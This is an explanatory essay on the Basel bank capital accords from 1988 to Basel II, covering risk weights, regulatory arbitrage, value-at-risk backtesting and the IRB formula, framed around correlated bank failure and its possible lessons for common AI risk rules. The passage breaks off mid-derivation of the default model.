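# The Basel capital accords, shared risk models and correlated bank failure, and what they suggest for common AI risk rules

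## What bank capital rules do, and why countries wanted a common one

The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' equity, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, issued the first accord (Basel I) in 1988 and replaced it with Basel II in 2004. It began issuing Basel III in 2010, after the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

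Critics argue that one worldwide rule led banks in many countries to take the same positions and make the same errors, so that they failed together in that crisis. Whether the critics are right also matters to people drafting common risk rules for artificial intelligence (AI), since a mistake in a threshold or test that every developer shares could affect all of them.

### Capital and leverage

A bank that lends $100 million might fund the loans with $95 million from depositors and $5 million from shareholders. The loans are the bank's assets, the deposits are its liabilities, and the difference is its equity. When a borrower fails to repay, the bank writes off the loan, and its assets and equity fall by the same amount. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), members of the Basel Committee's secretariat, stress in their lecture *Bank regulation and supervision* that this happens immediately and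 automatically.

| $ million | Assets | Owed to depositors | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a loss of 3 | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| After a loss of 6 instead | 94 | 95 | −1 |

The loss of 3 makes the shareholders poorer, but the bank can still cover every deposit and stays open. After the loss of 6, the bank could not repay all its depositors even if it sold everything it owns at full value. In practice, a bank can fail before its losses exceed its capital. Depositors who suspect a shortfall have a strong reason to withdraw before others do. The bank must then sell assets quickly for less than their book value, and each sale reduces its capital further.

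A bank can lend out its capital and need not keep it as idle cash. The bank in the example has lent out its shareholders' $5 million along with the deposits. Shareholders still have a reason to want less capital, because less capital means higher leverage, the ratio of assets to capital. Here leverage is 20, and a profit of $1 million gives the shareholders a return of 20%. If they had put in $10 million, the same profit would give them 10%. Leverage also multiplies losses, so a 5% fall in the value of the assets leaves the shareholders with nothing. Depositors whom the government insures have little reason to object to high leverage, and the public bears part of the cost of a failure. Esho and colleagues give this as one reason why governments regulate banks. They count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970 and cite an estimate that the median crisis in a high-income country cost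 around 35% of GDP in lost output over three years.

### Two ways to measure enough

The simpler measure is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, with no risk weights. A higher ratio means less leverage and a safer bank. The Basel minimum is now 3%. Two banks of equal size face the same requirement, even if one lends to stable governments and the other to property speculators.

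To tell such banks apart, supervisors give each asset a risk weight, the percentage by which they multiply the asset before they apply the capital requirement. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the capital ratio is

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets, with a minimum of 8%.

Esho and colleagues give the example of a home loan of 100 Swiss francs with a risk weight of 30%. Its risk-weighted value is 30 francs, and the bank must hold 8% of that, or 2.4 francs, as capital. The leverage ratio requires 3 francs for the same loan, so it is the stricter rule in this case. A company loan of the same size with a risk weight of 100% would need 8 francs. Under the risk-weighted rule alone, 8 francs of capital can therefore support 100 francs of company loans or 333 francs of home loans. The lower an asset's risk weight, the less capital a bank needs to hold against it, so a weight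 that is too low gives banks a reason to hold more of that asset and leaves them with too little capital against it.

The Basel Committee knew that it could use a simpler measure, the leverage ratio, instead of risk weights. The first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), gave three reasons for preferring risk weights. They allowed fairer comparison between banking systems with different structures, they made it easier to count commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and they did not discourage banks from holding safe, liquid assets. The third reason points to a real defect of the leverage ratio, which requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. The Committee added a leverage ratio only with Basel III.

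### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Both ratios describe one bank at a time. Suppose each of five banks has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10 billion. If the five hold identical assets and funding, anything that makes one fail makes them all fail, so the chance is 1%, which is 100 million times higher. A supervisor who examined the banks one by one would find each of them equally safe in both cases.

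The expected number of failures does not change either. With independent banks, about 4.9% of years bring at least one failure, nearly always a single one, whereas with identical banks only 1% of years bring any failure, but all the banks fail at once. Economists call it correlated failure when many institutions fail at the same time from a common cause. It does more damage than the same number of failures spread over time, because after a single failure healthy banks can take on the failed bank's customers and buy its loans. When every bank is in trouble, few can do this, and households and firms lose access to savings, credit and payments at the same time.

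Real banks fall between these two extremes, but even a small shared risk makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose nine tenths of each bank's 1% risk is independent of the others, and the remaining tenth comes from a once-in-a-thousand-years shock that brings down all five. The chance that they all fail together is then about 0.1%, ten million times the figure for fully independent banks. Banks can come to share a risk by holding the same assets or by reacting in the same way, for instance when similar risk models lead them to sell at the same moment.

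### How the Basel Committee came to write capital rules

The Committee began with a different problem. In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne, late in the afternoon. Levinson (2010) recounts in *Faulty Basel* that banks abroad had already paid Herstatt their side of several currency trades, but because of the time difference Herstatt had not yet paid its own. Those banks took losses, and the currency markets stayed disturbed for months. US regulators were meanwhile trying to prevent the collapse of Franklin National Bank in New York, which also had a large foreign-exchange position. The BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee) names both banks as the reason the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up the Committee at the end of that year.

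According to Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote a history of the Committee's early years, the governors worried most about the Herstatt collapse, the turmoil in the currency markets and whether international capital flows could last. A common capital standard came later. The Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided supervision of a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between the authorities at home and abroad. Supervisors then wanted to see each banking group's worldwide business as a whole, but the parts were hard to add up while every country had its own definition of capital and its own requirements.

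The matter became urgent in August 1982, when Mexico's finance minister told US officials and the International Monetary Fund that the country could no longer service its debt. Other Latin American governments soon followed. Sims and Romero's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s* reports that the nine largest US international banks held Latin American debt equal to 176% of their capital, and debt from all developing countries equal to nearly 290%. *The LDC Debt Crisis*, a history by the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, gives a lower figure of 217% for developing-country loans at the end of 1982, because it covers eight banks and counts their loan-loss reserves together with their capital. According to the FDIC's data, those eight banks had $22.1 billion in capital, about 4% of their $546.7 billion in assets. A loss of 46 cents on each dollar lent to developing countries would have wiped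 out the group's combined capital and reserves.

The big American banks had put themselves in nearly the same position as the five identical banks, largely through syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. They did so before any international capital standard existed, and the US government encouraged them. This case complicates the argument that the Basel accords made banks more alike in later years. The banks' shared trouble also affected supervision. US regulators let them delay recognising their losses because, Sims and Romero write, the regulators believed that full recognition would have shown the banks to be insolvent.

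Members of Congress wanted banks to hold more capital. The bankers replied that a US-only requirement would cause them to lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks. Japanese banks were then the largest in the world, and they could lend cheaply because regulators in Tokyo let them operate with very little capital. Congress addressed both concerns in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 (*International Lending Supervision*, United States Code, 2016). The act ordered the US banking agencies to set minimum levels of capital, and it told the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to maintain or strengthen theirs.

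The bankers' objection was self-serving, but it raised a real problem. Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence* observes that industrial nations all want international banks to be sound, but each also wants its own banks to be profitable, which pulls them towards competitive deregulation. Ortino's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* likewise lists preventing a "competition in laxity" among the Committee's purposes.

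The same conflict stalled the talks in Basel, since no country was eager to raise its own banks' costs. In Levinson's account, the United States and the United Kingdom broke the deadlock in 1986 with a bilateral agreement on capital. Japan feared that a US-UK plan would harm its banks, so it agreed to a joint negotiating position with the two countries. The remaining members then accepted a common standard somewhat weaker than the Anglo-American one. The Committee published *Proposals for International Convergence of capital measurement and standards* in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988, which gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%.

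The Committee wanted the accord to strengthen the international banking system and to reduce competitive inequality between banks of different countries. Strict national rules could have served stability well even if they differed from one another, but fair competition required common rules, so the Committee wanted countries to apply the framework as consistently as possible.

### How a standard without legal force becomes law

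The accord was an agreement among central banks and supervisors, not a treaty, and it has bound banks only through their own jurisdictions' rules. Under its Charter, last updated in June 2018, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee 2018). Its members, now 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, decide by consensus. They publish a draft standard, normally allow 90 days for comment and then agree on a final text. Major decisions go to an oversight group of central-bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. Each member then commits to putting the standard into its own jurisdiction's rules by an agreed date.

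Only that last step binds a bank. In the United States, the 1983 Act lets a banking agency issue an enforceable directive to a bank that falls below its required capital. A country that departs from the standard breaks no law, and Ortino lists this among the reasons for weak enforcement. Even so, the first accord spread beyond the Committee's members to virtually all countries with internationally active banks, according to the Basel Committee's own history. Levinson says one reason emerging economies adopted Basel II was that their supervisors wanted to prove themselves as capable as those in rich countries.

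The standards are also minimums. Any country could have required more than 8%, so the Committee is not solely responsible for thin capital. The common method of weighting risk was harder to avoid, because a country that raised the minimum but kept the Basel weights would not have changed how much capital banks needed for one asset relative to another.

### The charge against the accords

Two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Levinson concluded that the attempt to harmonise standards had "led many countries to make the same mistakes". The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Ortino quotes, argued that the Committee's standards had, if anything, magnified the risks to the system as a whole. Such criticism combines three claims that need different evidence.

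One claim is that the common rule set the wrong risk weights. Levinson gives the example of home mortgages. Regulators who followed Basel II required less capital against them than against loans to big companies, and banks in many countries then had too little to cover their losses when house prices fell. To check this claim, one can compare the risk weights with the losses that followed, and see whether banks moved towards assets with low weights. A single country with a bad rule of its own could have the same problem.

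The claim that the rule made banks alike is harder to establish. Levinson writes mainly of regulators who repeated one another's mistakes, but identical rules need not produce similar balance sheets, since two banks can respond to one rule in different ways. Banks can also make similar loans without such a rule, as they did in the 1970s. Esho and colleagues acknowledge that before 2007 apparently diversified holdings of US mortgages were concentrated in subprime loans (those to borrowers with weak credit), but they point to reliance on credit rating agencies and insurers' guarantees as well as to failed models. A critic has to show that banks were more alike under the accords than they would have been under separate national rules.

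Critics also say that the rule was slow to change. According to Levinson, national governments put off important reforms while they waited for multilateral agreements. A body that decides by consensus can correct an error only when every member agrees. Critics found flaws in the 1988 accord early on, but the Committee began work on a full replacement only in 1998 and approved it in 2004. Harmonisation is to blame for that delay only to the extent that national regulators would have fixed the same flaws faster on their own.

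## Basel I: fixed risk weights and how banks responded, 1988–1999

The first accord was 28 pages long, and a banker could check most of its arithmetic by hand. It defined capital, gave every asset one of five risk weights, and set the minimum capital ratio at 8%. US regulators turned it into their *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* in 1989.

### Two tiers of capital

The Basel Committee divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1 consisted of shareholders' equity and the reserves a bank discloses in its accounts, and it had to supply at least half of the 8% minimum, or 4% of risk-weighted assets. Tier 2 could supply the rest, and it included undisclosed reserves, general provisions against future losses, and subordinated debt. If a bank fails, holders of subordinated debt are repaid only after depositors and other senior creditors. Esho and colleagues point out that such debt absorbs losses only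 in liquidation.

The tier 2 list reflects bargaining among the members. Each national authority could decide which items its banks might use. One member country held that only core capital should count, and it told the others that it would keep pressing for a change. Banks could count 45% of the unrealised gain on shares as tier 2 capital, which suited Japan, whose banks held large portfolios of shares that had risen far above their purchase price. But in a July 1988 statement, the Basel Committee, then called the Committee on Banking Regulations, reported that it had rejected comments that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital.

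### The capital needed for $100 million of each asset

| Asset ($100 million of each) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) | Minimum capital ($ million) | Of which tier 1, at least ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of an OECD government | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 50 | 4 | 2 |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100 | 8 | 4 |

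The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of mainly rich countries. Bonds issued by OECD governments had a weight of 0%, so a bank could hold any amount of them with no capital against them. The fifth weight, 10%, was an option for certain public bodies.

### How the Committee chose the weights

The Basel Committee conceded that the weights rested on "some broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use them to price loans. It justified the lower weight for home mortgages by citing a very low record of loss in most countries, but gave no figures. One member felt strongly that the lower weight should also apply to other loans against property if the loan did not exceed 60% of the property's value.

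The Committee's decision to favour OECD members owed more to diplomacy than to the measurement of credit risk. It had consulted on whether to give all foreign countries one weight or to favour a group with high credit standing. Banks overwhelmingly preferred the group, partly because the risk of lending abroad varies so much between countries. The Committee said its most important reason was that seven of its member countries belonged to the European Community, which had committed itself to treating claims on any member's government or banks alike. A split between domestic and foreign borrowers would therefore have worked differently inside and outside the Community. Using OECD membership avoided that problem, but it was a poor guide to credit risk. A dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, carried a weight of 0%, while the same loan to the government of Singapore, a non-member,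 would have carried 100%.

The Committee also used risk weights to keep the international interbank market efficient and liquid. It gave any loan to another bank for up to one year a 20% weight, wherever the borrower was. A longer loan to a bank outside the OECD carried a 100% weight.

Within each class, the weights ignored differences between borrowers. A loan to the strongest multinational required the same 8% capital as a loan to a company close to default. The weights also ignored diversification, because the requirement for a portfolio was the sum of the requirements for its parts. Suppose one bank lends $1 million to each of 100 companies, and another lends $100 million to just one of them. Basel I required both banks to hold $8 million of capital. If each company has an independent 1% chance of defaulting, and a default means a total loss, the first bank has a chance of less than one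 in a million of losing more than $8 million, while the second has a 1% chance of losing the whole $100 million.

The Committee did discuss one way trouble at one bank could spread to others. When two banks buy each other's shares, both report more capital although no outside investor has put in money, and a loss at one then reduces the capital of the other. Some members wanted every bank to deduct such holdings from its capital. The Committee recognised the danger to the banking system but declined to make deduction a general rule, saying this could impede desirable changes in the structure of domestic banking. It left the decision to each national supervisor.

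### How banks lowered the requirement

Banks soon learned to lower their capital requirements without reducing their risk to match, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. The fullest early account is *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), by a working group that the Basel Committee set up to assess the accord before revising it. The paper compares the requirement to a tax. A bank that has to hold more equity than it would choose will pay lawyers and advisers to help it avoid the excess, as long as their fees are less than the cost of the extra equity.

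The oldest method, which Jackson and colleagues call cherry-picking, is to favor riskier loans among those with the same capital requirement, and it takes no legal work. Suppose that a bank can lend $100 million to a very safe company and earn $0.5 million a year after expected losses and other costs, or lend it to a riskier company and earn $1 million. Under a flat 8% requirement, each loan needs $8 million of capital, so the safe loan returns 6.25% on that capital and the riskier one 12.5%. If the safe loan needed only $3 million, it would return 16.7%, more than the riskier one. The flat requirement therefore gives the bank a reason to sell or turn away the safe loan and keep the risky one, which raises its risk without changing its reported capital ratio.

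Securitisation was a cheaper way to achieve the same thing. A bank sells loans to a legally separate company, a special purpose vehicle, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. If the investors take on all the risk, the bank is safer and should need less capital. But banks often promised to bear the first losses themselves so that the bonds would earn a high credit rating. Jackson and colleagues calculate the effect for a bank with $200 million of loans and $24 million of capital.

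| What the bank does | Loans it still holds ($ million) | First losses it bears on the other loans ($ million) | Reported capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its loans | 200 | – | 12.0% |
| Sells $40 million of loans and all their risk | 160 | 0 | 15.0% |
| Sells $42 million of loans and lends the vehicle $2 million | 158 | 2 | 13.9% |
| Has the vehicle make the $42 million of loans itself, and lends it $2 million | 158 | 2 | 15.0% |

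In the third row, the vehicle raises $40 million from investors and $2 million from the bank, and it repays the bank last. The bank therefore bears the first $2 million of losses, nearly 5% of the pool, which for good loans may be almost all the losses that ever occur. US regulators required $2 million of capital against this share, which is equivalent to deducting it from the bank's capital, so the ratio is 22 ÷ 158, or 13.9%. If the bank had kept the loans, it would have needed $3.36 million of capital for them. Securitising saves capital only if the first-loss share is below 8% of the pool. Rating agencies demand a smaller share for safer loans, so banks had the most to gain from securitising their best loans.

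The last row shows a refinement called remote origination. Because the bank never owned the loans, the rules treated its $2 million first-loss loan as an ordinary company loan, which needs $0.16 million of capital. The reported ratio is 15.0%, the same as for the bank in the second row, which has shed all the risk. Nearly all programmes that issued asset-backed commercial paper (short-term debt backed by a pool of loans) used this structure, and such vehicles became important again in 2007. Some banks went further and replaced the first-loss loan with contract terms that gave investors early repayment if the pool went bad, which in some cases needed no capital.

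The accord also left a gap for short-term credit lines. A company may draw on its credit line at the worst moment, so the accord counted half of the unused amount as a loan if the line's original maturity was over one year. An unused two-year line of $100 million therefore required $4 million of capital. The accord counted nothing for lines with an original maturity of up to one year. A 364-day line, renewed every year, gave the company much the same assurance and required no capital until the company drew on it.

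The one-year mark also affected loans to banks outside the OECD. Shortening a $100 million loan to such a bank from 13 months to 11 cut the required capital from $8 million to $1.6 million. Jackson and colleagues compared lending to countries with equal credit ratings inside and outside the OECD, and found that lending to non-OECD countries was more concentrated in short-term loans. They call the risk weight only a possible cause, since equally rated countries can differ in other ways. If the weight did contribute, the common rule gave banks in many countries the same reason to make loans that they could decline to renew within months.

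### What happened to capital

The working group reviewed more than 130 papers and data from the member countries. The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, with the largest rises in countries that started near or below 8%. The banks did add capital, although arbitrage can also raise a reported ratio. Jackson and colleagues counted 96 cases, each covering one country's banks in one year. Capital grew in 88 of them, and risk-weighted assets also grew in 70 of those 88, so banks did not reach their higher ratios mainly by shrinking.

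Whether the accord caused the rise is harder to say, because investors were also pressing weak banks to find more capital. Most of the studies model a bank as closing part of the gap between its actual ratio and its target in each period:

change in ratio = α × (target ratio − previous ratio) + random error

Here α is the share of the gap that the bank closes. Nobody can observe the target, so researchers estimate it from the bank's finances and the state of the economy. They then test whether banks near the regulatory minimum raise their ratios faster than other banks.

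Banks close to their minimum capital requirement generally raised their capital ratios. *The Impact of Capital Requirements on U.K. Bank Behaviour* (Ediz, Michael and Perraudin, 1998) used quarterly data on 94 banks from 1989 to 1995 and found that those near their minimum raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than banks with ample capital. Rime's similar study of 154 Swiss banks found a very small effect. Aggarwal and Jacques found a large effect in the United States in 1991–1993, between 2 and 8 percentage points a year. But a law Congress passed in 1991 required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell too low, and *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior* (2008), a cross-country study, warns that the law's effects are difficult to separate from those of the accord. No comparable group of unregulated banks existed, and Jackson and colleagues conclude that none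 of the studies proves that the requirements raised capital.

In Japan, the negotiated term that let banks count unrealised gains on shares as capital did visible harm. These gains made up 93% of the banks' tier 2 capital in 1988. When the Tokyo stock market fell, the proportion dropped to 70% by 1990 and 40% by 1992, and all the big banks were hit together because they held the same kind of asset. They cut their lending abroad by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994. Peek and Rosengren, whose work the group reviewed, traced the effect to commercial property loans in California, New York and Illinois. The US offices of Japanese banks with many problem loans cut back in all three states, although local conditions differed widely, so weak demand from borrowers is an unlikely explanation. The banks had owned the shares before 1988, and the accord did not make them buy any, but by counting the gains as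 capital it turned a fall in one stock market into a simultaneous shortage of capital at many banks.

### Whether banks took more risk

Some economists argued on theoretical grounds that a flat requirement would push banks towards the riskiest assets within each class, while others argued that banks with diversified portfolios would reduce their risk. Testing this directly required data on the quality of the loans inside each class, which banks did not publish. Sheldon instead used share prices to estimate how much the asset values of 219 banks in several countries fluctuated between 1987 and 1994. The fluctuations grew in the United States, both at banks that raised their capital ratios and at those that did not, and shrank in Japan, where most banks raised theirs. Jackson and colleagues treat all these results with caution because the studies do not control for other influences on risk,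 and they judge the evidence inconclusive.

The evidence on the volume of securitisation is firmer. Federal Reserve staff estimated that in March 1998 vehicles sponsored by the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of non-mortgage securities outstanding. That equalled, on average, more than a quarter of the companies' loans, and about half at several of them. In Europe, new issues by banks and other firms grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. These figures include securitisation done to borrow more cheaply or to spread sources of funds, but they omit cherry-picking through loan sales and several newer arbitrage techniques. The group concluded that arbitrage was starting to undermine the meaning of the capital ratio for certain large banks.

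Supervisors therefore knew about the problem well before the crisis of 2007. In a paper of 2000, David Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, who took part in the working group, described how banks used securitisation and off-balance-sheet companies to hold the same assets with less capital. According to Econlib (2009), the paper shows that the Federal Reserve was aware of the practice and describes it largely sympathetically. Some sympathy is reasonable, because if 8% is far more capital than a safe loan warrants, a bank that cannot avoid the requirement may have to leave safe lending to others. But this justifies avoiding only the excess requirement, not reporting a higher capital ratio while the loans left on the bank's books are the worse ones.

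### The case for a crude common rule

Levinson, a critic of the accord, accepts that banks everywhere hold more capital than they did in the 1970s, and counts this among the substantial achievements of three decades of negotiation. By 1999 around 100 countries had adopted the accord. It also gave investors a single public number for comparing banks across borders, and Jackson and colleagues think this may have made pressure on weak banks more effective.

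National rules could have produced some of the rise in banks' capital ratios without the accord. The United States and the United Kingdom had introduced minimum ratios in 1981. Shrieves and Dahl found that between 1983 and 1987, US banks below the 7% minimum then in force raised their ratios by 1.4 percentage points a year more than other banks did. The accord itself more plausibly raised ratios in countries where banks started with little capital and governments were reluctant to act alone.

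It is doubtful that the accord made competition fairer. The standard deviation of average capital ratios across countries fell from 1.6 percentage points in 1988 to 0.8 in 1992, but was back at 1.6 by 1996. Wagster studied the share prices of 57 banks in seven countries around 18 announcements, from the US-UK statement of 8 January 1987 to the signing of the accord on 11 July 1988. Only the Japanese banks showed a significant overall effect, a gain of 32%. Investors apparently did not expect the accord to cost these banks, its main targets, much.

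Simplicity was the accord's other advantage. With five weights and published categories, a supervisor could recalculate a bank's requirement from its balance sheet without having to judge the bank's own opinion of its borrowers. A finer scale would have reduced the gains from arbitrage, but it would have required far more information and given banks more room to argue. Banks also found new ways round each change to the rules, and a post on a law blog at the University of Oxford (2017) describes regulation and arbitrage as evolving almost in lockstep. By the late 1990s, even this ease of checking had become less useful for the largest banks. A supervisor could confirm that a bank's ratio was 15%, but could not tell from the ratio whether the bank had sold or kept the risk of its securitised loans.

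## Banks' own models enter the rules: the 1996 amendment and Basel II

Basel I required banks to hold capital against the risk that borrowers fail to repay, but not against the risk that bonds, shares, currencies or commodities lose value while a bank is trading them. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised capital charge for this market risk, and banks complained that it was inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. Banks already used statistical models to estimate their trading losses and wanted supervisors to accept the results. The Committee agreed in a revised proposal of April 1995 and issued the final rule in January 1996. Eight years later, Basel II let banks use their own estimates for loans as well.

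### Value-at-risk as a capital requirement

The 1996 amendment used value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. The Committee chose a probability of 1% and a period of ten trading days, and it required every model to use at least one year of past prices. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defines the capital charge as the higher of two amounts:

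- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average daily VaR of the previous 60 business days.

Banks could calculate VaR in several ways. In one simple method, a bank takes today's positions and works out what they would have gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days. One per cent of 250 is 2.5, so the one-day VaR lies between the second-worst and third-worst results. If the one-day VaR is $10 million, the bank can multiply it by √10 to get a ten-day VaR of about $32 million, assuming each day's price change is independent of the last. If VaR has been steady, the charge is three times the ten-day VaR, or about $95 million. The bank multiplies the charge by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8%, and adds the result to its risk-weighted assets.

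With one year of data, the estimate depends on two or three bad days. A longer history would contain more of them but would respond more slowly when markets change. The Committee recognised that a short history could give a very low VaR if it coincided with an unusually calm period. It still chose a minimum of one year, partly because its tests suggested that different banks' models would then give more similar figures for the same positions. That helped supervisors compare banks, but it also meant a calm year could lower VaR at all of them together. If daily price movements halve, VaR roughly halves, and a bank can double its positions without needing more capital. In the United States, the market risk proposal described in the Federal Register (1996) used the same ten-day holding period, 99% confidence level and one-year minimum history.

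VaR also doesn't measure how large the rare losses beyond it could be. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $32 million even if one could never lose more than $40 million and the other might lose $400 million. The Committee named several more weaknesses when it defended the multiplier of three. Extreme price movements happen more often than under the normal distribution that many models used, and volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models also generally ignored trading within the day and could not adequately capture exceptional events. The multiplier was meant to cover all of this, but after heavy trading losses in the crisis, the Committee acknowledged in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) that the 1996 approach did not capture some key risks.

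Many banks thought the multiplier was too high, and some told the Committee that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept the multiplier but made concessions on other points. The 1995 proposal would have made banks calculate VaR separately for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities and add up the results. The final rule let them use past correlations between these markets, so a bank could report a lower total if losses in one had tended to come with gains in another. Banks also objected to a floor on the charge for specific risk, meaning price changes specific to one issuer's securities. A bank that modelled this risk still had to hold capital equal to at least half the standardised charge for it, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured it for debt securities. The Committee kept the floor in 1996 but dropped it in September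 1997, a change that the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* summarises.

### How supervisors checked the models

A bank that understates its VaR needs less capital, so the Committee added a back-test, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened. *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) uses one-day VaR because a trading portfolio changes too much in ten days for a fair comparison. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, which are the days among the last 250 on which it lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, and the supervisor raises the multiplier if there are too many.

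| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if VaR really covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The last three columns show why the Committee wanted three zones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about 11% of the accurate ones, but if they waited for ten, they would miss 78% of the models that cover only 97% of days. With normally distributed results, a 97% VaR is 1.88 standard deviations and a 99% VaR is 2.33, so a bank using the 97% model would face a capital charge about a fifth too low. That model would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance of landing in the green zone.

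The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring a poor model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound to avoid the increase. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic, and the supervisor should also investigate the model.

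The calculation treats each day's result as independent of the others, and the Committee knew that this assumption could fail. When markets change suddenly, a bank may have many exceptions in a few weeks, all from one cause. In the yellow zone, the Committee thought a higher capital requirement more appropriate when the exceptions came from a correctable fault in one bank's model than when they came from a burst of volatility that "nearly all models may fail to predict". Even in the red zone, it allowed leniency after a major change in markets, though only in the most extraordinary circumstances. This was fair to individual banks, but it made supervisors most lenient towards the errors that banks were most likely to share. The test also did not measure how one bank's trading affects another's losses, although critics soon argued that similar VaR models lead banks to sell at the same time.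 The Basel Committee has kept the three zones in its later rules, with amber in place of yellow.

### Basel II's three pillars

The 1996 amendment left the weights for ordinary loans as they were. The Committee first proposed replacing them in June 1999. After two more proposals and three studies of the likely effect on banks, it issued Basel II in June 2004. Banks could start using the new rules at the end of 2006, or at the end of 2007 for the most advanced methods.

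The Committee arranged Basel II in three "pillars". The first, the minimum capital requirement, kept the 8% ratio, the definition of capital and the main structure of the market risk rules. It also added a charge for operational risk, which covers losses from failed systems, staff errors, fraud and similar events. Under the second pillar, supervisors review how each bank assesses its own risks and can require more capital than the minimum. The third requires banks to publish information about their capital and risks so that investors can judge them.

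The first pillar offered two methods for loans. Banks using the standardised approach based their risk weights on ratings from agencies such as Standard & Poor's, rather than on Basel I's division between OECD members and other countries.

| Rating | Loan to a government | Loan to a company |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 0% | 20% |
| A+ to A− | 20% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 50% | 100% |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | 100% |
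| B+ to B− | 100% | 150% |
| Below B− | 150% | 150% |
| No rating | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a loan to an unrated company oddly needed less capital than a loan to one rated B, so a weak company without a rating had little reason to get one. The Basel Committee also cut the weight for home mortgages from 50% to 35%. It kept the weight for commercial property loans at 100% because they had repeatedly caused trouble for banks in many countries.

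The other method was the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which put a bank's own estimates of default risk into a formula set by the Committee. A bank needed its supervisor's approval to use this approach. The Committee wanted requirements to follow risk much more closely than under Basel I, whose flat weights had encouraged banks to sell safe loans and keep risky ones. It also expected banks to manage risk better if their capital depended on the quality of their own systems, and it counts this among the major benefits of Basel II. Banks had asked for capital rules that reflected changes in how they measured risk, and they broadly supported the plan.

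The Committee wanted to keep total required capital about the same while giving banks an incentive to adopt the advanced methods. After its impact studies, it multiplied the risk-weighted assets from the IRB formula by 1.06 to hold that total steady.

The Committee also refused to let banks use full credit models, which would have calculated the capital requirement for a whole loan portfolio, including the correlations between borrowers. It was not satisfied that such models were reliable, that supervisors could check them, or that their results were comparable between banks. Credit models were harder to check than trading models. A VaR model for one trading day at 99% produces about 250 results a year, with two or three exceptions if it is accurate. A credit model for one year at 99.9% produces one result a year, with an exception about once in a thousand years if it is accurate. Supervisors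 could compare a bank's predicted default rates with actual defaults, but no bank had enough history to test the extreme loss that set its capital.

### The IRB formula

The formula separates two kinds of loss. A bank expects some borrowers to default every year, and it should cover this expected loss through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital is for the unexpected loss, the amount by which a very bad year exceeds the average. The requirement for each dollar of a loan is

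K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults | The Committee in the "foundation" version (45% for an ordinary unsecured company loan); the bank in the "advanced" version |
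| R | Correlation between borrowers' fortunes | The Committee |
| 0.999 | Confidence level | The Committee |
| N | Standard normal distribution function: the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value | – |
| N⁻¹ | The inverse of N: the value that the variable falls below with a given probability | – |

The risk weight is 12.5 × K, and the bank applies it to the amount the borrower is likely to owe at default. Banks using the advanced version also estimated this amount themselves.

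The expression inside N comes from a simple model of default. A company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of the year. The change in their value depends partly on a common factor X, which affects every borrower, and partly on the company's own luck Y:

change in asset value = √R × X + √(1−R) × Y

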